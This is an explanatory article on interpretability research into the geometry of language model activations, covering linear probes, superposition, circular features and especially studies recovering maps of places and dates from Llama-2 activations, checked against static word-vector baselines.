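# Geometric structure in language model activations: maps of places, circles of numbers and directions for truth

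## What activations are and what it means for them to have a shape

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one piece at a time. To do this, it turns every piece of the text into long lists of numbers called activations. A list of numbers can give the position of a point, just as two numbers do on a map, so researchers can collect the activations for a set of related words or sentences and look at how the points are arranged. Some sets form regular patterns. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used a linear formula to recover the latitude and longitude of places from activations. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported a circle for the days of the week, and the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a direction, found by Marks and Tegmark, that separates true statements from false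 ones. Studying such patterns is part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

### From a sentence to a list of numbers

Suppose we give Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, the sentence "The city of Paris is in France." The software first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are short words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. All seven words in the sentence are common enough to have their own tokens, and the full stop is another, which makes eight (not counting a marker that the software puts in front of every text).

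For each token, the model looks up a vector, here an ordered list of 4,096 numbers. At this stage "Paris" has the same vector whether the text is about France or Texas. The vectors then pass through 32 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as a running sum, in which each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. The paper calls this running vector the residual stream. Each layer's attention mechanism copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "Paris" can come to reflect the words "city of" before it. The rest of the layer works on each token's vector separately.

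An activation, sometimes called a hidden state, is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer. Our sentence produces 8 × 32 = 256 activations, which contain a little over a million numbers in total.

Information moves only forward through the text, so the activation at the final token, the full stop, is the only one that can draw on the whole sentence. When Gurnee and Tegmark tried to recover the publication dates of news headlines, their formula did better on a full stop placed after the headline than on the headline's own last token. They concluded that full stops hold some summary of the sentences they end. The full stop is therefore a natural place to look for a property of a whole statement, such as its truth.

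After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a prediction of the next token. It scores every token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of this vector with that token's output vector, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives the rule as P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y)), where λ(x) is the final vector for the text x and γ(y) is the output vector for the candidate token y. At the token "in", a good model gives "France" a high probability. At the full stop, it predicts how the next sentence begins.

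Interpreting any single one of the 4,096 numbers is rarely useful. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one rotated the whole space, and rotated the matrices that act on it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space and arrangements of points, and pay little attention to individual coordinates.

### The measuring tools

Activations with only two numbers are enough to show how the tools work.

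A direction is a fixed vector in activation space. Projecting an activation onto it gives one number, the dot product of the activation with the direction (scaled to length 1). The activation (2, 1) projects onto the direction (0.6, 0.8) as 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0, and the activation (4, 2) projects as 4.0. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. Both activations have a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the direction, since they differ only in length. A value of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

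Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions, called components, along which a set of vectors varies most. It needs no labels. For the four points (1, 1), (2, 2.1), (3, 2.9) and (4, 4), the first component is about (0.71, 0.70) and accounts for 99.9 percent of the variance, so a point's position along that direction describes it almost completely. Most pictures of activation shapes plot the first two or three components.

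A linear probe is a linear formula that a researcher fits to labeled activations to predict some property, without changing the model itself. The formula multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, then adds the results and a constant. With weights (10, −5) and constant 30, the activation (2, 1) gives 10 × 2 − 5 × 1 + 30 = 45, which might be a guess at a city's latitude. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights for each property, and a formula with that many weights can fit a few thousand labels perfectly even when the labels are random. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore add a penalty for large weights, a method called ridge regression. More importantly, they score the probe on held-out items, which they did not use to fit it.

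For quantities, the usual score is R², the share of the variance that the probe accounts for. Suppose four held-out cities lie at latitudes 10, 30, 40 and 60, and the probe predicts 15, 25, 45 and 55. The squared errors add up to 100. Guessing the mean, 35, for every city would give 1,300, so R² is 1 − 100/1,300, or about 0.92. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing the mean scores 0, and a probe that does worse than the mean on new items scores below 0.

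For yes-or-no properties, a common score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive item above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.5 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six pairs of one true and one false statement, so AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

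These tools only observe activations, but two others change them. Activation patching replaces part of a model's activations with those from another prompt and lets the computation continue. If replacing the vector at "Paris" with the one at "Rome" changes the prediction from "France" to "Italy", the output depends on what that vector contained. Steering moves an activation along a chosen direction or curve, and the researcher observes how the output changes as the activation moves farther.

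### Concepts as directions that add up

Much of the field works from the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that each concept has its own direction, and that an activation is the sum of the directions for the concepts the text involves, each multiplied by that concept's strength. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes the activation for two features with strengths x₁ and x₂ and directions W₁ and W₂ as x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, adding a term for each further feature present.

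The idea is older than today's models. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues noticed that in word embeddings, which give each word one vector, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen", as if the same step led from male to female for people of any rank. Such analogies work less reliably than this famous example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, solved 75 percent of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30 percent in a larger test with other kinds of relation. GloVe vectors are static, meaning that a word keeps the same vector in every sentence.

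Park and colleagues found that people used "linear representation" to mean at least three things. The differences between paired words (man and woman, king and queen) point in the same direction, a linear probe can measure the concept, or adding a vector can change the concept without changing others. They proved that the three meanings are connected under certain assumptions, and tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the paired words lined up with a common direction better than random pairs did. They also added a male-to-female vector to the model's activations for the text "Long live the". Without the vector, "king" was the most likely next word. At a strength of 0.2, "queen" was the most likely, and at 0.4, "king" was no longer among the top five.

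These results concern only the last layer, just before the prediction, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

Park and colleagues also showed that training does not determine the angles between concepts, which matters for any picture of a shape. One could stretch the space of final activations, compress the output vectors to match, and get identical predictions for every text. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.71, but stretching the first coordinate tenfold raises it to 0.995. A straight line stays straight under such a stretch, and a circle becomes an ellipse with its points in the same order, so claims about order are safer than claims about exact angles or distances. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that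 the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

### More concepts than dimensions

A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model surely needs more concepts than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, the model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. These features then interfere with one another. For example, if five directions are spread evenly in a plane, 72 degrees apart, a feature at full strength adds 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour. Such interference does little harm if few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. The networks stored only the two most important features when features were active most of the time, but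 stored more, with some interference, when features were rarely active. Elhage and colleagues considered it very unclear how far this applies to real models. Some suggestive evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Representational Capacity* (2026) notes that researchers have extracted millions of interpretable features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, far more than the model has dimensions.

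Crowding also means that a good direction for reading a concept (a probe) may not be a good direction for adding it (a steering vector). Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with "cat" and "happy". Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8). A text with "cat" at strength 2 and "happy" at strength 1 then gives (2.6, 0.8). Projecting this onto the "cat" direction yields 2.6, which is too high because "happy" contributes 0.6. The probe (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to "happy", so it yields exactly 2.

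Garg and colleagues also calculated that if at most k of m features are active at a time, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough for linear probes to read all of them. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But making ten times as many features active at once requires roughly a hundred times as many dimensions.

### What a curve would look like

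Some quantities fit badly on a line. If the days of the week lay along one direction from Monday to Sunday, Sunday and Monday would be the farthest apart, even though they are consecutive days. On a circle, day number k (Monday being 0) sits at (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7), and Sunday is next to Monday. Mathematicians call a curve or curved surface of this kind a manifold, and a sine and cosine pair that encodes a position within a repeating period is a Fourier feature. The first coordinate alone doesn't identify the day, because Tuesday and Sunday both have a first coordinate of 0.62 and differ only in the second.

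Researchers often average the activations from all prompts that share a value, such as those whose answer is Wednesday, and draw a curve through these averages, which are called centroids. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) do this for Llama-3.1-8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*.

The difference between the straight line and the curve matters when steering a model. Halfway from Monday to Thursday on the straight line, the activation is near the circle's centre, at 22 percent of its radius, and far from the points for all seven days, whereas halfway along the curve it is between Tuesday and Wednesday.

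A circle lies in a flat plane and can be described as two linear features, the sine and the cosine, so it is compatible with the idea that activations are sums. Elhage and colleagues concede that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. However, the circle does rule out the idea that every concept has its own single direction.

### Four questions for any claimed shape

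If a probe scores well on held-out items, the activations contain the information it was trained to find, at least for the model, layer, property and dataset in the experiment. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is testable only once it names all four. Their example is a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white reached 62 to 75 percent accuracy. When Nanda and colleagues instead used linear probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy reached 99 percent. A poor score may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong property.

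Gurnee and Tegmark raise the worry that the probe, rather than the model, may have organised the information in their map. Suppose the activations record only which country a place is in, with one direction per country. The probe could then learn to attach a latitude of 46 to the France direction and 62 to the Norway direction, which would put every city at the centre of its country. The result would look like a map, but the geography would have come from the labels used to fit the probe. One way to check is to leave whole countries out of the fitting.

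A probe alone cannot show whether a model uses the information in an activation, because information can be present there without affecting the output. Patching and steering can show this if done with care. A large change to an activation may produce one that no ordinary text would, and Wurgaft and colleagues note that steering in a straight line often makes a model's writing less fluent.

Held-out items are an easy test of whether a structure holds on new data, because they usually come from the same collection as the items used for fitting. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction for factuality in Google's Gemma 3, using yes-or-no questions with no conversation before them. The direction cleanly separated right from wrong answers on new questions. But when the questions followed a short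 exchange in which the user declared it "opposite day" and the model gave two reversed answers, the wrong answers fell on the factual side. After the team refitted the direction with opposite-day examples included, it still reversed in longer role-play conversations, though mainly for questions about the subject of the conversation.

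## Fitting a map to the activations of place names

Researchers can look for a map inside a language model by taking a list of places with known coordinates, recording the model's activations for their names, and fitting a formula that predicts the coordinates from the activations. Gurnee and Tegmark tried this on nine models in 2023 and presented the results at ICLR in 2024. Three were Meta's Llama-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The other six were Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI built for studies of this kind, with between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. All nine date from 2023 and are far weaker than the models of late 2026, but anyone can download them and so get the access to activations that the method requires.

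### Collecting the names

The largest list holds 39,585 places from around the world, such as Los Angeles, the Caspian Sea and St. Peter's Basilica. Gurnee and Tegmark took them from DBpedia, a database of facts from Wikipedia, and dropped any place whose article had fewer than 5,000 views in three years, since a model may know little about such places. A second list covers 29,997 places in the US, including counties, zip codes and colleges, and a third covers 19,838 schools, churches, bridges and other sites in New York City. Three more lists have dates instead of coordinates: when historical figures died, when songs, films and books came out, and when *The New York Times* published its headlines.

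The details of such lists matter because shortcuts in them can raise a probe's score. About a quarter of the world names ended with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". The probe reads the activation at the last token, which would have been "Iowa", so Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote the name as "Iowa's Dallas County". They also kept each artist's works together in either the fitting set or the test set. Otherwise a probe could learn from some Queen songs when the band was active and score well on the others. The world list still favors English-speaking countries because it comes from English Wikipedia, and it has more railway stations for the United Kingdom than for any other country.

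### Ridge regression

Each name goes through the model by itself, and at every layer the researcher saves the activation at the last token, the only one that can reflect the whole name. In the largest Llama-2 an activation has 8,192 numbers. The activations at one layer form a matrix A with a row for each place and 8,192 columns, and the true latitudes and longitudes form a matrix Y with two columns. Fitting the probe means finding the weights W that solve

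Ŵ = argmin ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The term ‖Y − AW‖² is the total squared error of the predictions. The term λ‖W‖² penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, the method is ordinary least squares.

The penalty matters because activations barely vary along many of their thousands of directions. Suppose a place has a value of 0.01 along one such direction, and the probe places it 5 degrees too far south. A weight of 500 on that direction would fix the error, but it would also move a new place with a value of −0.02 10 degrees south for no good reason. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) shows how the penalty prevents this. Along a principal component whose squared singular value (a measure of how much the data vary along it) is d², ridge regression multiplies the least-squares fit by d²/(d² + λ). If λ is 10, a component with d² = 1,000 keeps 99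 percent of its contribution and one with d² = 1 keeps 9 percent. The penalty also biases predictions toward the mean, so they bunch together more than the true values do.

Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation. This means predicting each place in the fitting set with a probe fitted to all the others, repeating this for each candidate λ, and keeping the value with the smallest error. Ridge regression has a shortcut that makes this fast. They did not use the test places to choose λ.

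### How accurate the map is

The scores below are R² on held-out names, using activations from 60 percent of the way through each Llama-2 model. For places, they combine latitude and longitude.

| List | Names | 7B, linear | 13B, linear | 70B, linear | 70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
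| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Larger models score higher on every list. The Pythia models do much worse than the Llama-2 models, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama-2 on 2 trillion. In all the models, the score rises steadily through the first half of the layers and then levels off. This agrees with earlier research on how models recall facts, which found that early and middle layers supply most of the information about a subject, usually at the last token of its name.

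An R² of 0.91 leaves room for large errors, since the typical error is still about 0.3 standard deviations. If the longitudes on a list have a standard deviation of 70 degrees, that is 21 degrees, or some 1,100 miles at the latitude of New York. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *muddles about models*, pointed out that the published map puts a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic Ocean, and argued that correlating with location is no substitute for having a map. Ridge regression may partly explain the misplaced cities, because it pulls predictions toward the average position, which could well be in the Atlantic for a list full of North American and European places.

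Marcus also describes a test suggested by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, which is to ask the model how far one of the misplaced cities is from a city that the probe places correctly. If the answer is right, the model did not get it from the probe's coordinates. That would be good evidence against the idea that the model uses this particular map, though the model could still use other geographic information in the same activation.

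Gurnee and Tegmark expected the low scores for New York because few of the sites are famous. They noted that the largest model had its greatest relative advantage on this list, and suggested that big enough models might form detailed maps of single cities. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reexamined the scores by measuring how well the spelling of a name alone predicts its location, for example through a state or borough name or a number in it. For the world and US lists, spelling accounts for half to two-thirds of the raw R². The probes still recover 63 to 77 percent of the variance that spelling leaves unexplained, so the activations contain information about location that is not in the names. (If spelling alone gives 0.6 and the probe scores 0.9, the probe has recovered 0.3 of the remaining 0.4, or 75 percent.) For New York, however, one cannot tell from the scores whether the models have a map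 of the city or rely on clues in the names, and a larger model may just use such clues better.

In *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, Ruder lists several older and smaller models that also encode geography, and argues that we can judge recent models only by comparing them with these. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that even static word vectors reach an R² of about 0.5 on the same places.

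### Does a more flexible probe do better?

A linear probe can fail even when the information is present. If latitude were stored along a tight spiral, no single direction would track it, but a flexible enough formula could still recover it. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also fitted a small neural network with 256 hidden units to the same activations. A much higher score for the network than for the linear probe would have suggested a curved arrangement.

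The network never did much better than the linear probe. Over three models and six lists, its largest gain in R² was 0.020, and in half of the 18 comparisons it did worse on held-out names. They took this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, or at least that a linear formula can decode them. The weaker reading is safer, because the network is an imperfect guide to what a flexible probe could find. Its R² for headlines in the smallest model was 0.467, well below the linear probe's 0.564, even though such a network can imitate a linear formula closely, so it must have overfitted or trained badly in that case.

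### Does the model need to be asked?

In the main experiment, the model's input is only the place name. Gurnee and Tegmark also tried putting a question before the name, such as one asking for the place's latitude and longitude, or a hint that the place is in New York. Neither made much difference. This makes sense for a model that predicts text, because it processes the name before the text that follows, which could be about anything from the local climate to the nearest airport.

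Writing names in capitals did lower the scores, probably because the model then splits the words into unfamiliar tokens. Putting ten random tokens in front of the name lowered them more, which surprised Gurnee and Tegmark. A probe's score therefore applies to names in the setting where it was measured, and a map fitted to bare names may be less accurate for names in running text.

### Leaving out whole countries

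To test whether a probe had merely attached coordinates to a separate direction for each country, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes without one country's places and checked where the probes located them. They did the same with US states, New York boroughs, and centuries, decades or years.

They scored these tests by proximity error, which adjusts for how crowded a region is, because an error of 300 miles matters more on the US East Coast than in Siberia. A place's proximity error is the fraction of other places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. A score of 0.07 means that 7 percent of the other places are closer, and guessing gives 0.5.

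In the 70-billion-parameter model, the error for world places rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when their country was missing from the fitting data. For US states it rose from 0.121 to 0.188, and for New York boroughs from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not far from guessing. The error for dates rose much less. For historical figures it went from 0.115 to 0.119 when their century was missing. But this is an easier test, because a missing century has a neighbor on either side and a probe can interpolate between them.

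The probe usually placed a country missing from its training data in the correct direction from the center of the map, but at the wrong distance. If the activations held only a separate, perpendicular direction for each country, the probe would have no information about a missing country and would put all its places near the average position. The activations therefore hold more than that. Gurnee and Tegmark still call the result weak evidence, because the model might have features for larger or overlapping regions. A feature for Scandinavia, for example, would shift Norway's predicted position north even if the probe had been trained only on Sweden and Denmark.

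They used the same method to test whether one map works for all kinds of place. A probe fitted without a given type, such as natural landmarks, might fail on it if the model represented the latitudes of cities and lakes in different directions. The average error for world places rose only from 0.113 to 0.147. It rose more for entertainment, from 0.159 to 0.271, when books or films were left out. The order of the predicted dates was still largely correct, so the error was mostly in the overall offset. Such a shift is likely because songs, films and books are spread differently over time.

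### Using fewer dimensions

To make it harder for the probes to memorize, Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted some using only the largest principal components of the activations, which cut the number of weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000. They measured R² and the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the predictions with the true order. With about a dozen components, the probes put places roughly in order from north to south and from east to west. It took many more components for R² to get as high as the Spearman correlation.

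Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that location accounts for enough of the variation to appear in the top components, but that the model's coordinates differ from degrees, so the probe needs extra weights to convert between them. The largest of these components separated types of entity, such as cities from buildings. A plot of the first two components for a list that mixes these types may therefore show no map, even though a probe can recover one.

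### Latitude and longitude, or a globe?

The researcher chooses what the probe predicts, and latitude and longitude are an odd choice in one respect. A linear probe treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees that doesn't wrap around, which Davis also observed, according to Marcus. Suva in Fiji is at 178 degrees east and Apia in Samoa is at 172 degrees west, so they are about 10 degrees of longitude apart, but the numbers the probe has to predict differ by 350.

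On a globe this problem disappears. A place at latitude φ and longitude θ has the three coordinates

x = cos φ cos θ, y = cos φ sin θ, z = sin φ

which puts Suva at (−0.95, 0.03, −0.31) and Apia at (−0.96, −0.14, −0.24), close together as they should be. jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, fitted linear probes to these coordinates. The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the places came from Gurnee and Tegmark's world list. The average distance between true and predicted positions, in a straight line through the Earth, was 535 miles, about the distance from Paris to Berlin. This figure leaves out some 7,000 places for which the model could not name the country, so it describes places that the model knows reasonably well.

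Coordinates on a flat map and coordinates on a globe overlap a great deal, so finding both in the activations doesn't show that the model contains two separate maps. For latitudes spread evenly between 60 degrees south and 60 degrees north, a straight line accounts for 99.7 percent of the variance in z = sin φ, so a probe that can find latitude can find z almost as well. But no linear formula can compute x and y from longitude over the whole range, so the activation must hold more about a place than two numbers on a flat map. The experiment doesn't show which of these coordinates, if any, the model uses.

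The target of a probe can also be derived from the data. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, searched for the smooth function of location that a linear probe predicts best, then for the next best one uncorrelated with it, and so on. For US places in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, the probe predicted the best function better than either latitude or longitude. Modell then combined the top 32 functions into new ones that were each near zero over most of the country, and many of these picked out individual states. A similar analysis of release dates separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s.

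These findings raise again the question that the missing-country tests left open. A function that is high in Texas and near zero elsewhere is not a linear function of latitude and longitude, so the activations must also contain something like state membership. Gurnee and Tegmark had conjectured a similar arrangement, in which the model represents a place by its nearest reference points at several scales, such as continent, country and neighborhood, and coordinates emerge as weighted sums of these.

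### Space neurons and time neurons

All the evidence so far comes from probes that researchers fitted to the known locations of places. Gurnee and Tegmark next looked for parts of the model that track location without having been fitted to it. Each layer contains thousands of small units called neurons. Roughly, a neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream with its input weights, applies a nonlinear function, and adds its output weights to the stream in proportion to the result. It therefore works somewhat like a probe that the model learned in training.

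Gurnee and Tegmark searched for neurons whose input or output weights have a high cosine similarity with the directions of their probes, and found some that track location or date fairly well on their own. One neuron in layer 19 of the smallest Llama-2 has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. The same neurons respond to several types of entity, which supports the idea of a shared map. They are also useful evidence because, unlike the probes, they were not trained on coordinates. But the model has about 350,000 neurons, and the ones they report are the best of these.

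To find out whether the layer-19 neuron affects what the model writes, the researchers held the neuron at a series of fixed values while giving the model prompts stating that a famous work by a named creator "was written in 19". Changing that one value was enough to change the decade the model predicted for the song, the film and the book they tried. They compared the results with those for nine other neurons in the same layer.

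For places, they only switched neurons off, by holding them at zero while the model read Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they listed the ten predictions whose loss rose most. Switching off one space neuron raised the loss by 1.97 on the word "Europe" in a sentence that calls Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe, so the probability of that word fell to about a seventh of its former value. For another space neuron, the ten predictions were mostly about climate and included several codes from the Köppen classification. Switching off the time neurons mainly worsened predictions of album and song titles, as in a sentence about a song released in June 1993 as the fourth single from an album. A neuron that tracks the period would help the model guess such a title, but so would a neuron for pop music. The ten worst cases are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and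 they are weak evidence of what a neuron does in ordinary text.

Modell ran a larger test of whether the model uses dates. For 1,400 songs, films and books, he added a vector for a target year to the activation at the last token of the title, and recorded how likely the model was to give a release year within two years of the target. The interventions had some success, with peaks at layers 8 and 14, depending on the work's decade. The effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and was gone from layer 20 on, yet a linear probe reads the year about as well in the later layers as in the middle ones. The model has probably already copied the relevant information to later tokens by then.

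### Newer models

The basic result also holds in models other than Llama-2. *More than Correlation* (2023) recovered coordinates with linear probes from two older models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, and jacob_drori's post reproduces the flat map in Llama-3. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reported an R² of 0.62 for latitude and 0.66 for longitude on held-out cities in Qwen3-1.7B, which has about a fortieth as many parameters as the largest Llama-2. These scores may be lower than 0.91 as much because of the list of cities as because of the model.

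Within cities, the evidence from newer models is weaker. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three recent open models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, describe locations in Los Angeles and London. Without extra training, two of the three produced descriptions that matched the real ones less well than randomly chosen descriptions did. The team also grouped the models' hidden states into clusters and plotted them on a map of Los Angeles, where the clusters were scattered almost at random. Training on descriptions from Airbnb listings made location easier to decode, even with nonlinear probes.

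This experiment differs from the New York one because the models had to describe a location instead of starting from the name of a school or a bridge. All three models are also smaller than the largest Llama-2, so the results do not show whether a much larger model would form a map of a city.

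## Checking the map against what word statistics already contain

A probe can score well even if the model has no map. The probe may have memorized the answers, or it may rely on associations between words, since the name of a town tends to occur near the names of its country and its neighbors. Researchers check for memorization by giving the probe random labels, and for word associations by fitting the same probe to word vectors that no language model has processed.

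### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorize. They used ELMo, an early language model, and probes that assign each word in a sentence one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appears. A probe can predict these labels only by memorizing each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

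A linear probe reached 97.2 percent on the real labels and 71.2 percent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's score on the real labels is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network is so good at memorizing.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes, but *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task may be trivial and look nothing like natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a random model. Accuracy on the control task therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe.

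Memorization is less of a worry for maps. It helps in Hewitt and Liang's data because most test words also occur in the fitting set, but it doesn't help with held-out names in a list where each place appears once. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) ran this control on 3,527 cities. Linear probes fitted to shuffled coordinates missed by about 6,900 kilometers on average, while those fitted to the real coordinates missed by 3,100 to 4,500, so the latter were using real information about location.

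However, they also tested Word2Vec, whose vectors are static. Its average error was 3,447 kilometers, smaller than that of four of the five language models. With a more flexible probe, it did better than all five.

### Placing cities from newspaper text

Liétard and colleagues use Copenhagen and Malmö to explain how word vectors could contain geography. The two cities are in different countries, but people often write about the bridge between them, so their names occur together. Thousands of such co-occurrences could provide enough information for a rough map.

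Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, had already made such a map of 50 large US cities from newspapers of the mid-1990s. They gave each city a vector based on the paragraphs in which its name occurred, and computed the cosine similarity of every pair. They then used multidimensional scaling to arrange the cities on a plane so that similar ones were close together. Unlike a probe, this method does not use the true coordinates. With text from *The Wall Street Journal*, one axis had a correlation of 0.61 with longitude and the other 0.32 with latitude. The method cannot determine which end of the map is north, because a mirror image fits the similarities equally well.

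Newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, which could have produced the result, so Louwerse and Zwaan also counted how often two cities' names occurred within a few words of each other in a trillion words of web text. They found correlations of 0.36 and 0.32. For comparison, when 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a blank sheet, their average positions had correlations above 0.8 with both coordinates.

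Gurnee and Tegmark knew of this research and replied that the older studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. They added that the largest model Liétard and colleagues tested had 345 million parameters, about 1/200 as many as the largest Llama-2. But they did not try static vectors on their own lists, which were much longer.

### The same places with static vectors

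Elan Barenholtz ran this check in *World Properties without World Models*, using the lists of world places and historical figures. He kept the ridge regression and the split into fitting and test sets, but replaced the activations with static word vectors. The vector for a name is the average of its words' vectors, so the vector for "Caspian Sea" lies halfway between those for "Caspian" and "Sea".

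For places, static word vectors reached an R² of 0.50 with GloVe, 0.56 with Word2Vec and 0.59 with fastText, while Gurnee and Tegmark reported 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama-2. For years of death, the static vectors reached 0.42 to 0.57, and Llama-2 reached 0.79 to 0.84.

Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors resemble those of place names in one part of the world, to see what such a probe might be detecting. Names of eastern places had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", western ones to American universities such as "purdue", and southern ones to words such as "dengue". Each of these words narrows down the location a little, though none gives a coordinate.

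Averaged word vectors are at a disadvantage because London in England and London in Ontario share one. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. These vectors are learned from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. The table covers the 5,984 test places that have such a vector. Where it gives a pair of numbers, the first is for latitude and the second for longitude.

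| Vectors | R² | Correlation within countries | Median error (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 |
| fastText, average of words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.12 / 0.08 | 3,038 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 |
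| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 |

The article vectors match Pythia-2.8B on R². For years of death they reach 0.80, close to Llama-2-7B's 0.82. But Pythia's median error on places is half that of the article vectors. R² depends on squared errors, so a few places predicted on the wrong continent can lower it a lot even when the other predictions are precise.

The article vectors also have an unfair advantage. Each one is already matched to a specific place, whereas a language model has to identify the place from its name, and the vectors were trained on Wikipedia, which is also the source of the list of places. Barenholtz calls them an existence proof that fixed word associations are enough to get most of the probe's score once we know which place a name refers to.

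Before Llama-2-7B's first layer, the vector at a name's last token predicts latitude with an R² of 0.49 and longitude with an R² of 0.56, about the same as GloVe. Averaging the starting vectors of all the name's tokens raises these only to 0.53 and 0.60. The rest of the increase, to 0.88 for both, comes from the model's processing of the name.

### A predictor that knows only the country

A model could gain this extra accuracy and reach an R² of 0.91 without any information about where in a country a place is. Barenholtz compared the probes with a predictor that receives each place's true country and guesses the average coordinates of that country's places in the fitting set. It puts Lille and Marseille at the same point in the middle of France. Its R² is still 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than that of the largest Llama-2, because only 3 to 4 percent of the variance in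 coordinates lies within countries.

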